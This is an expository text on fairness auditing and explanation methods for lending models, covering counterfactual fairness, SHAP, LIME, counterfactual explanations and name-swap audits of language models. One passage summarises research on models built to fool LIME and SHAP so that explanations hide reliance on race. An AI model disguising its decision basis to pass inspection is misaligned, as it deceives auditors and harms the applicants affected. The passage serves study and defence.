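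Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) extend this kind of calculation to larger causal models in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*. Their software proposes graphs that fit the data, the user removes those that contradict expert knowledge, and the software samples many sets of equations for each remaining graph to produce an interval rather than a single number. They applied the method to COMPAS and found that being African-American was associated with higher scores through common causes of race and score, such as birthplace, and that being older directly lowered the score.

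### The dispute over demographic parity

In the references example, the lender approves half of each group in both worlds, so it satisfies demographic parity whether or not it is counterfactually fair. Yet Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two requirements are practically equivalent, and they offer a theorem for each direction.

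According to one theorem, a counterfactually fair rule also satisfies demographic parity, meaning it approves each group at the same rate, if background factors are independent of the protected attribute. Suppose such a rule approves 20% of Black applicants. It would also have approved 20% of those same people had they been white. Under the independence assumption, white applicants have the same mix of background factors, so the rule must approve 20% of them too.

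Silva accepts this result for simple cases, and an auditor can use it as a test. If the assumption holds, the gap between 20% and 30% shows that the lender's network is not counterfactually fair, though not that it wronged this particular applicant. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for university admissions when there are no hidden common causes.

The assumption can fail, however. Suppose a lender approves everyone born in the north and nobody else. If 70% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants were born there, those are also the approval rates. The rule is still counterfactually fair by the 2017 definition, because race does not cause a person's birthplace. Versions of the definition that permit some effects of race also lose the link with demographic parity.

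The other theorem states that anyone can modify a rule that satisfies demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one. The method is to assume that the rule's output is itself the background factor. Because the output has the same distribution in every group, this invented factor is independent of race, and a rule that returns it never uses race. Applying this method to the references means assuming the impartial world, in which each reference is a background factor that race cannot change.

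Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they may build a causal model of their choice, and that a rule with demographic parity can fail counterfactual fairness under a causal model someone else specifies. On this reading, the theorem is correct but weak, because it shows only that the rule is counterfactually fair under some causal model. Silva objects that the proof uses a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause, and summarizes the result as "Strong Causal Assumptions ⇒ (Demographic Parity ⇒ Counterfactual Fairness)".

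Silva is right on the question that matters to an auditor, because an auditor has to judge the lender in the world that exists and cannot choose a convenient one. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), for example, still repeats the claim of equivalence without this condition.

Rosenblatt and Witter's experiments are more convincing than their paper's title. The law-school model based on personal remainders assumes that these remainders are independent of race and sex. When Rosenblatt and Witter compared four groups formed by race and sex, the remainders for the entrance exam differed far more than expected by chance (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸). The data therefore contradict that causal model, at least as they fitted it. The model based on inferred knowledge passed the same test, so it remains possible, though not proven.

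*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) examined how badly errors in the data distort various fairness measures and found demographic parity the most robust. For this reason, an auditor should probably still report it as a separate finding.

### Hidden common causes

The birthplace example involves a hidden confounder, an unmeasured factor that affects two variables and so makes one look like the cause of the other. A hidden confounder can change the verdict on one person as well as the approval rates.

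Under the lender's original three-parameter score, a Black applicant who earns $25,000 and has missed one payment scores 0.5 + 0.125 − 0.2 = 0.425, below the threshold of 0.5. In the earlier causal model, prejudice in hiring costs a Black applicant $20,000 a year. As a white applicant, she would have earned $45,000 and, with the same missed payment, scored 0.525. The lender would have approved her, so its rule was unfair to her.

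But Black applicants might come more often from regions where everyone earns less. If region accounts for $8,000 of the $20,000, race itself lowered her income by only $12,000. Without that effect, she would have earned $37,000 and scored 0.485, and the lender would still have refused her. The verdict on her case changes when the effect of race falls below $15,000. Whether to count region as separate from race is also a judgement, since her family may have lived there because of racial segregation.

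Working out how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion is called sensitivity analysis. Statisticians trace it back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, adapted it to counterfactual fairness in a study whose authors include Kusner and Silva:

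1. Fit a causal model with no hidden common causes and train a fair model on its personal remainders.
2. Fit a rival causal model in which the remainders of different variables are correlated, as they would be if, say, motivation raised both college grades and exam scores.
3. Use the rival to generate each person's counterfactual record.
4. Give both records to the fair model and average the squared differences between its predictions.
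5. Raise the permitted correlation and repeat.

On the law-school data, unfairness rose quickly at small correlations, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. The researchers suspect that errors in the fitted equations caused the early rise and numerical problems caused the later one. A survey of British health service staff gave a similar curve. On both datasets, ordinary models, with or without race as an input, had higher unfairness scores than the fair model did at any correlation.

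That last comparison is weaker than it sounds because the study measured the two kinds of model differently. It scored the ordinary models by how far their predictions lay from the fair model's, and the fair model by how far its own predictions moved under the rival causal model. The experiments also varied only the causes that grades, exam scores or survey answers might share with one another, and did not test a hidden cause shared by race and income, such as region.

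The data may also leave people out. Silva discusses an example from *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022), in which a law-school applicant has a disability that halves the time she can study. Few people with that disability apply, so she is probably exceptional, but a causal model fitted only to applicants could treat her as average. Silva replies that the modeller can assume that nobody would score lower without the disability, and build a prediction that rises with both the actual score and the score without the disability. She would then rank at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same actual score. This works, but it adds another assumption that nobody can check.

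### Whether race can be varied

All these calculations assume that "the same woman, but white" means something. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2018 that this is the wrong way to detect discrimination. With Lily Hu, she later suggested that diagrams of what a social category consists of might work better than diagrams of what it causes. If being treated as Black by schools, employers and landlords is part of what it is to be Black in the United States, then a causal model that puts the woman's "race" in one box and its effects in others divides a single thing.

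Building on this work, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) point out in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that every counterfactual requires a choice about what to keep fixed, and that different choices can produce contradictory verdicts. In the lender's equation for income, the applicant's accent, school and parents' savings might belong in the background factor U or among the effects of race, and the mathematics does not determine which.

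Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for a bundle of more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, experimenters already change the race an employer perceives by putting different names on identical job applications. Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause, since it can plausibly lead, through a chain of events, to a lost job or loan, and Silva more bluntly calls the objection an "old favorite zombie".

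The reply works best for perceived race, where an experiment gives the counterfactual a clear meaning. But swapping names is close to a flip test, so it misses earlier discrimination that, for example, lowered an applicant's income. To account for that, an auditor would do better to replace "had she been white" with specific changes, such as "had her employers paid her what they paid white colleagues". This narrower claim is easier to defend, and people can debate the evidence for it even if they disagree about what race is.

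### When fairness requires a lottery

Another objection is that counterfactual fairness can have bad results even if the causal model is correct. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) consider a college that knows only each applicant's race and test score. They assume that race affects scores unpredictably, so an applicant with a given score might have had any other score as a member of another group. They prove that a counterfactually fair college must then admit every applicant with the same probability.

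If the applicant with the best chance of admission has a 90% chance, her chance had she belonged to the other group must also be 90%. That second figure is an average over all the scores she might then have had, and no score gives a chance above 90%, so every score in the other group must give exactly 90%. Anyone else in her group would also have had one of those scores had they belonged to the other group, so their chance must be 90% too. Everyone therefore has the same chance of admission, which can be at most 50% if the college has room for only half of its applicants.

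Adding the applicant's age, which race does not affect, would let the college select by age but still not by test score. The result no longer holds if race shifts every score by the same amount, because the college can then set thresholds for each race that differ by that amount. This case is the top row of the earlier table, with a correlation of 1. In the other rows, only a lottery would be fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues think a constant shift would be rare in practice.

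Their broader theorem covers several causal definitions of fairness. Under mild conditions, for almost every possible population, if a rule satisfies one of these definitions, there is another rule that every decision-maker in a large class would prefer. In the college example, the class contains everyone who wants more graduates and either wants more diversity or is indifferent to it. The college could admit the best-prepared students from each group, with a somewhat lower threshold for the disadvantaged group, instead of holding a lottery. In a simulation of 100,000 applicants, a policy without the fairness constraint produced more graduates and more diversity.

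"Worse for everyone" here means worse in the view of everyone who judges admissions by the totals, not worse for each applicant. Some applicants who would have won the lottery lose out under the alternative. Someone who thinks race should never deprive an individual of a place can accept the theorem and keep that principle. Even so, the theorem is a serious warning against using the definition as the only rule for designing admissions.

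Silva stresses that counterfactual fairness constrains predictions, and that a college can add other goals, such as a minimum intake from some group, when it turns predictions into decisions. The final decisions may then not be counterfactually fair, even though the predictions were. Silva also suggests that when a borrower's business fails because customers are prejudiced, governments, charities and banks should share the cost rather than leave it to the borrower.

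### Fairness under rival causal models

If experts cannot agree on one causal model, a lender could try to be fair under all the plausible ones, but exact fairness soon becomes impossible. A fair rule must treat a good reference the same way for both groups in the impartial world, whereas in the biased world it must treat a good reference for a white applicant like a bad one for a Black applicant. A rule that meets both requirements has to ignore references altogether.

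*When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) proposes requiring only approximate fairness. The user chooses two numbers, ε and δ. For each person and each causal model, the outputs for the actual and counterfactual records must differ by at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If ε is 0.1, the lender could give applicants with a good reference a 55% chance of a loan and those with a bad one a 45% chance. In the biased world, a change of race would then shift anyone's chance by exactly 0.1.

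To train such a model, developers add a penalty to the usual error whenever the difference exceeds ε under any of the causal models, and they increase the penalty's weight until the condition holds. Russell and colleagues tested this on the law-school data and on COMPAS, with two causal models each, and required the condition to hold for 95% of people under both. Looser limits brought accuracy closer to that of an unconstrained model. Developers use counterfactuals only in training, so the finished model can score a new applicant without them.

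Russell and colleagues advise against averaging over the causal models, weighted by how likely each one is, although this would be simpler. The average could hide severe unfairness under one of the models, and a regulator may want to know the worst case.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the method still needs a finite list of candidate causal models and provides no way to get one. The objection is fair because if every model on the list omits the same hidden cause, their agreement is only weak evidence that the verdict is right.

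### A procedure for the auditor

An auditor can use these methods without claiming to know the one true causal model:

1. **Write down the graph and who vouches for it.** For each arrow, and each missing arrow, record the evidence and the person responsible. A labour economist might vouch for the effect of race on pay, and a credit officer for the effect of pay on missed payments. Record also which effects of race count as unfair, which is a value judgement.
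2. **Test what is testable.** Check that the personal remainders do not differ by race if the causal model assumes they don't. If the graph has race affecting missed payments only through income, and no hidden causes, then Black and white borrowers with equal incomes should miss payments equally often. Discard or repair causal models that fail.
3. **Vary the hidden causes.** Find how strong one would have to be to change the verdict, and ask the experts whether that strength is plausible. Vary the untestable parts of the equations too, such as the correlation between a person's actual and counterfactual scores.
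4. **Require approximate fairness under several rival causal models.** Choose ε and δ before looking at the results, and include at least one causal model proposed by someone who expects the opposite verdict.
5. **Report where the verdict flips.** Give the result for each causal model, including the worst, and name the assumption that makes the difference.

A narrow range of results is not necessarily reliable. In an experiment on artificial data, Valério and colleagues forbade any arrow from the protected attribute to one of two other variables. That assumption, rather than the data, made the predictions vary less from graph to graph than they did under any other set of assumptions, and fewer decisions appeared to depend on the attribute.

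The auditor could report that the lender's rule was unfair to the applicant who earns $25,000 if race lowered her income by at least $15,000 a year. The auditor could also report that estimates of this effect range from $12,000 to $20,000, depending on how much of the income gap comes from region. The lender and the applicant would then know which fact they disagree about.

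## Explaining a single decision to the person affected

An auditor can test the lender's rule for discrimination without explaining to the refused applicant why she did not get the loan. The lender could give each input variable an attribution, a score for how much it contributed to her result. It could give her a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the lender to approve her. Or it could replace its network with a formula short enough to print in the refusal letter. Whatever the law entitles her to, she needs an explanation that is true of the model and useful to her.

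### Dividing a score among the input variables

Suppose a model scores applicants from 0 to 100 using only income and postcode. For one applicant, the score depends on which of the two facts the model has:

| Facts the model has | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 40 |
| Income only | 55 |
| Postcode only | 50 |
| Both | 80 |

Together the two facts add 40 points. If the model gets her income first, income adds 15 points and postcode then adds 25. If it gets her postcode first, postcode adds 10 and income then adds 30. SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, averages a variable's contribution over every possible order:

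- income: (15 + 30) ÷ 2 = 22.5
- postcode: (10 + 25) ÷ 2 = 17.5

The attributions add up to 40. Taking her postcode out of the full application would remove 80 − 55 = 25 points, not 17.5, and taking out her income would remove 30. These two losses add up to 55 rather than 40 because 15 of the points appear only when the model has both facts, so they are counted in both losses. SHAP splits those 15 points equally between postcode and income.

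The 17.5 is the postcode's share of the gap between her score and the starting score. The 25 is how far her score would fall if the model had her income but not her postcode. The auditor can't tell from either number what she would score if she lived somewhere else, and has to enter another postcode and run the model to find out.

With ten variables there are about 3.6 million orders, so software usually estimates the averages from a sample. Lundberg and Lee prove that only this division of the score meets three conditions. The attributions must add up to the output, and a variable missing from the application must get zero. If the model changes so that a variable contributes at least as much as before in every combination of variables, its attribution must not fall. These are sensible rules for dividing a score among variables, but the applicant may have asked for a different kind of explanation.

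Most models cannot run with a variable missing. The software therefore fills the gap with values from other people's records and averages the results, often on the assumption that the variables are independent of one another. The choice of those other people can change the answer. Take the lender's three-parameter score, 0.5 + 0.5 × income − 0.2 × missed payments, and the woman who earned $40,000, missed two payments and scored 0.3. For a formula like this, each attribution is the parameter times the difference between her value and the comparison group's average:

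| Comparison group's averages | Group's average score | Her income | Her missed payments | Her score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60,000 and 0.5 missed payments | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| $30,000 and 0.5 missed payments | 0.55 | +0.05 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

Her income counts against her in the first row and in her favour in the second, although neither she nor the formula has changed. A refusal letter that quotes an attribution should therefore name the comparison group.

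### Approximating the model near one applicant

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a year earlier, relies on the fact that a curve looks almost straight from close up. It needs only black-box access:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the application.
2. Run them through the model and record the outputs.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
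4. Fit a simple formula with a few variables to the weighted results.

The parameters of the simple formula are the explanation. They describe how the model behaves for applicants similar to this one and may be quite wrong for others.

Whoever explains a decision by fitting a simple model to similar cases must choose how similar those cases have to be. Suppose a model's score rises by 0.01 for every extra $1,000 of income up to $45,000 and then stops rising. For a woman who earns $40,000, a line fitted to incomes within $5,000 of hers has a slope of 0.01 per $1,000. A line fitted equally to all incomes from $20,000 to $60,000 has a slope of about 0.007. The first line accurately describes the effect of a small raise but badly overstates the effect of a large one.

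To check LIME against known answers, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models to classify book and DVD reviews using no more than ten words of any review. LIME found over 90% of the words these models used. This is encouraging, but a person could have read these models without help.

### The smallest change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, without describing how the model works. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a lender refused someone with an income of £30,000 but would have approved the same person with £45,000. The paper proposes such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

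Software finds the change by turning training around. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the parameters, while this search holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the application, to make the following sum as small as possible:

λ × (output − target)² + distance from the real application

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the variable's usual spread (its median distance from the median) and adding up the results. This measure tends to produce explanations in which only one or two variables change.

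The woman who scored 0.3 would have reached 0.5 with either one fewer missed payment or $40,000 more income. If the usual spread of missed payments is 1, the first change has a distance of 1. The distance of the second depends on how much incomes vary:

| Usual spread of income | Distance of a $40,000 rise | Smallest change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 | 2 | One fewer missed payment |
| $40,000 | 1 | Tie |
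| $50,000 | 0.8 | $40,000 more income |

When several changes tie for closest, *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) holds that the full explanation is an "or" statement covering all of them. Software then has to find them all, which is harder than finding one.

Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a small network that predicts law students' grades, searching for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a college grade-point average of 3.7 and an entrance-exam score of 48, the search with an unscaled measure changed the grade-point average to −1.6, which is impossible. Grade-point averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a huge change in grade-point average counted as small. With a measure scaled to correct for this, the grade-point average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

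For both Black students among their five examples, the scaled search also changed the student's race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. If a search leaves race unchanged, the predictions may still depend on it, because the search reports only some of the facts behind a decision. They recommend giving people several different explanations, both because each is incomplete and because the smallest change may be one the person cannot make. The lender would still choose which explanations to send, and could write only about income if it did not want to discuss postcodes.

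Russell also co-wrote the 2017 paper on counterfactual fairness, but the two ideas use the word "counterfactual" differently:

| | Counterfactual explanation | Counterfactual fairness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What changes | Any input variables, as little as possible | The protected attribute |
| Other variables | Stay the same | Change if the protected attribute affects them |
| Result sought | A different decision | No change in the chances of each output |

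Kasirzadeh and Smart trace the difference to two theories of what makes a counterfactual true. Explanations usually rely on the theory of the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, in which a counterfactual's truth depends on what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours, while fairness research uses causal models. The first approach needs a ranking of worlds by similarity, and the table of income spreads shows how much can depend on that ranking.

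### Advice that does not work

An explanation that holds every other variable constant can be correct and still be bad advice. Suppose an applicant scores 0.45, and the lender tells her that $10,000 more income would have brought her to the 0.5 needed for approval. She takes a new job that pays $10,000 more, but loses the 0.09 that the network had added for her long record with one employer. Her new score is 0.41, and the lender refuses her again.

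Conversely, a raise from her present employer might help her pay her bills on time, in which case less than $10,000 might have been enough.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore propose looking for the smallest set of actions that would change the decision, rather than the nearest approved application. That requires a causal model, which raises the difficulties described in the last section. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, reports a proof that, without the full causal model, nobody can guarantee such advice will work. It also describes a method that works with high probability if the user knows only which variables affect which.

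Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that they treat variables as independent, and they defend this when the purpose is to find errors in a person's record. If a clerk mistyped the applicant's income, correcting the entry changes nothing else on her record, so an explanation that holds the other variables constant shows her which entries to check. If the explanation is meant as advice about the future, the lender should at least say which other facts it assumed would stay the same and how long it expects to use the same model and threshold.

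### Explanations of networks that know nothing

One way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a model with no learned behaviour to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps this way. These maps are attributions that highlight the pixels in an image said to matter. The researchers replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change.

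Randomising the network changed the maps from the simplest method, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and from a method called GradCAM. Maps from two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed practically the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an untrained program that outlines the objects in a picture. A viewer who sees a neatly outlined bird may conclude that the network based its decision on the bird, even though the outline comes from the photograph.

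In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. Maps from Integrated Gradients, a popular method related to SHAP, also kept the shape of the digit, although many pixels switched between counting for and against the answer.

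Later work has qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that they depend on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed its version of the test, in which images contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the randomisation with eight methods and found that DeepLift and its SHAP version do respond to it.

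Interpretability methods can still produce false findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper collects similar false findings about random neural networks and recommends that researchers routinely compare each method's results with those from a randomised copy of the network. It calls this test a low bar, because a method can respond to the network's parameters and still describe their effect incorrectly.

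### Models designed to pass inspection

LIME and SHAP compute their attributions from a model's outputs, so the attributions depend on the model, unlike the output of an edge detector. But many of the loan applications they run through the model are artificial, and a dishonest lender's model might treat those differently from real ones.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that this can work. They began with models that decided purely by race or gender, using data on 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS, 1,994 communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. They then disguised the models so that the explanations would point to a harmless variable:

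| Data | Cases in which LIME was misled | Cases in which SHAP was misled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% |

The models disguised to fool LIME made the same decisions as the originals in every real case. Those disguised to fool SHAP did so in only 91%, 75% and 80% of real cases, in the order of the table. *SHLIME* (2025) revisits the COMPAS experiment to look for a defence.

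An auditor with the lender's real decisions would have caught these models easily by comparing approval rates by race, without needing any explanations, because a model that decides by race alone approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. A subtler model would be harder to catch, which is a good reason to test with real applications as well as artificial ones.

### When honest methods disagree

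Even with no deception, different methods often give different explanations of the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee recalled two explanations of a refused loan that disagreed on whether the applicant's bankruptcy had counted for or against the refusal.

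The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven variables, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the variables in partly opposite orders. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than 10% of the top words. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.9 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the correlation between two other methods was 0.001.

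Explanation methods sometimes disagree because they measure different things. In the three-parameter score, the effect of a small change is +0.5 per $100,000 of income and −0.2 per missed payment, so a method that measures this effect would rank income first and give it a positive sign. With the richer comparison group, the woman's SHAP values were −0.1 for income and −0.3 for missed payments, which reverses both the ranking and income's sign. Both results are correct, because earning more would raise her score and she earns less than most of the group.

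Practitioners seldom have a way to settle conflicts between explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the responses were either a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or an admission that they did not know. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

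### What an attribution cannot reveal

An applicant who reads that her income contributed +0.1 to her score might infer that a higher income would raise it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences can be as unreliable as guesses.

A person can't tell from a SHAP attribution alone whether earning more would raise her score. Two models might use income as their only input and both give her a score of 0.5, but earning $5,000 more would raise her score in one and lower it in the other. If the average score is 0.4 in both models, income gets an attribution of +0.1 in both, because SHAP's attributions must add up to the difference between her score and the average.

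The theorem covers every method whose attributions add up in this way and that treats variables separately when the model does. If someone uses these attributions to decide between two possibilities, such as whether or not more income helps, the worst-case success rates for the two possibilities add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves. The proof requires a model flexible enough for its output to curve between one applicant and the rest, such as a reasonably large neural network, so it does not apply to the three-parameter score.

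A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of simple curves, the attribution had the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They used five methods to predict whether raising a variable would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that variable. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behavior near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

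Their remedy is to test the model directly. Running it once on an altered application is enough to test a single change, but broader questions take more runs. In one of their calculations, it takes about 20,000 runs to check whether a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels and catch over 90% of real effects with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions can also fail for very simple functions when inputs are correlated, but finds that scoring groups of inputs can avoid the problem. In the first example of this section, this would give income and postcode a single score of 40 points together.

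### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with a deliberately flawed model. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and asked whether the students trusted the model and how they thought it worked. They then showed the same pictures with LIME's explanations and asked again.

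| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway, but the change is large. In another experiment, people without technical training compared two models that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. The first scored 94% on its test set but only 57% on real web pages, because it relied on clues such as email headers. The second scored 89% and 69%. Most participants who saw explanations chose the second model, even though the first had the higher test score.

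Other research is less favourable. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which found that supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. They also cite a study by Kaur and colleagues, which found that data scientists did not understand explanation tools well and could not use them effectively to find faults.

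These findings are compatible. Anyone can see that snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf. A loan officer who reads that "short time at current address" lowered a score by 0.10 cannot judge that reason as easily, because the deduction could reflect real risk, a proxy for race or a mistake. Explanations probably help most when the reader would recognise the error at once.

### Models simple enough to read

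In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do serious harm, and that developers should build models people can read instead. The woman with the three-parameter score needed no LIME or SHAP because the formula itself was a complete and exact explanation.

Rudin's side answers the usual objection that readable models are less accurate by pointing out that many models can fit the same data about equally well while processing the information in substantially different ways (D'Amour, 2021, *Revisiting Rashomon*). The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Researchers call all the models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best one's the Rashomon set.

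*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains why noisy outcomes favour simple models. Borrowers lose jobs and fall ill in ways that can't be predicted from a loan application. Such noise limits how accurate any model can be, so many models come close to that limit. If these models are varied enough, a simple one will probably closely approximate one of the complex ones and be almost as accurate. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that in many domains there is no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

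Equally accurate models can disagree about individual applicants, just as two training runs of the same network can. Suppose two models assess the same 100 applicants and each is wrong about 10, with no applicant misjudged by both. The models disagree about 20 applicants, and accuracy gives the lender no reason to prefer either one. The lender can therefore choose on other grounds. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) mentions fairness and monotonicity, a guarantee that, for example, an extra missed payment never raises a score. An applicant can fairly ask why the lender chose a model that refused her over an equally accurate one that would have approved her, and no explanation of the chosen model answers that question.

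Lundberg and Lee take the other side, writing that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, which is why methods like theirs exist. Nobody has a short formula that predicts the shape of a protein as well as AlphaFold or writes like a large language model. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, however, reports that some neural networks for images have been as accurate as ordinary ones while basing their decisions on comparisons with past cases. Those networks are easier to follow, but still far more complex than a short formula.

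A readable model can also be unfair. Wachter and colleagues describe research by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues in which relying mostly on variables that people considered fair made models less accurate and slightly more racist.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that in high-stakes decisions, developers should always try to build an interpretable model as accurate as the black box, and that most never try. This is a sensible starting point for lending. The lender can train both kinds of model on the same past loans and compare them on the same test set. If the interpretable model is half a percentage point less accurate, it would make about 250 more wrong decisions among 50,000 applications a year, and the lender would have to weigh those against being able to tell every applicant exactly how it reached her score. If the two are equally accurate, the lender has little excuse for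 keeping the black box.

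## Auditing decisions made with language models

Suppose the lender replaces its network with a language model. It now sends the model the applicant's whole file, including her letter, her employer's reference and her bank statements, instead of 200 input variables. It asks the model to approve or refuse the loan and give reasons. The refused applicant would now get a fluent paragraph about her missed payments. The model produces this paragraph as it produces any other text, by predicting one token after another, even though it looks like the explanation she wanted.

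### What changes when the input is text

An auditor of the old network could change one of its 200 input variables and hold the rest fixed, but a letter has no fixed list of variables, and a name, a pronoun, a club or a turn of phrase may indicate race or sex. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models suggested less prestigious jobs in response to African American English.

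The same input can also produce different outputs. Software usually picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the lender's model might approve a borderline file on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday. When temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, is zero, the software always picks the most probable token, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) warn in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that outputs can still differ.

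The lender's instructions to the model, called the prompt, are also part of the input. In one hiring study that Keita and colleagues describe, acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of the prompt. An audit therefore applies only to the model, prompt and settings that were tested, and its results may no longer hold if the lender rewrites even one sentence of the prompt.

### Sending the same file under two names

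Social scientists have long tested employers by sending them fictitious applications that differ only in the name. In one American study that Keita and colleagues cite, researchers sent out over 83,000 applications, and employers contacted people with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often. An auditor can do the same to a language model, far more cheaply and with real files:

1. **Copy each file and change only the signal.** Remove the applicant's name and anything else that identifies her, then make one version for each group. Keep a version with no name as well.
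2. **Randomise the names and the order.** Draw from many names per group, so that one unusual name cannot drive the result. Put every file under every group, and shuffle the order if the model compares several applicants at once.
3. **Repeat the runs.** Send some identical copies to find out how often the decision changes by itself.
4. **Compare within each file.** Estimate the difference between versions and its uncertainty.
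5. **Plant a known bias.** Alter some results by a fixed amount and check that the analysis finds it. An audit that misses a planted bias cannot rule out a real one.

Say the auditor makes a Black version and a white version of 1,000 files and sends each to the model once. The invented results are:

| | Black version approved | Black version refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White version approved | 270 | 50 |
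| White version refused | 30 | 650 |

The model approves 320 white versions and 300 Black versions, a gap of 2 percentage points. Only the 80 files with different decisions carry information about the gap. If names made no difference, these files should split about evenly, and McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

(|50 − 30| − 1)² ÷ (50 + 30) = 361 ÷ 80 ≈ 4.5

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and one at least this large about 3% of the time. The standard error of the gap is √(50 + 30 − (50 − 30)² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000, or 0.89 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.25 to 3.75 points. If the auditor had instead sent 1,000 different files for each group and found the same approval rates, the margin of error would have been about 4 points either way, too wide to distinguish the gap from chance.

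Suppose the auditor sends the white versions again, unchanged, and 60 decisions flip. Most of the 80 mixed results could then be noise. This noise doesn't favour either group, so it doesn't explain the overall gap, but it does mean that no single mixed pair shows the model wronged a particular person. To learn about one applicant, the auditor has to run both versions of her file many times. If the model approves her white version in 14 of 20 runs and her Black version in 10 of 20, the gap is 20 points, with an interval from −10 to 50. At the same rates, 100 runs of each would narrow the interval to between 7 and 33.

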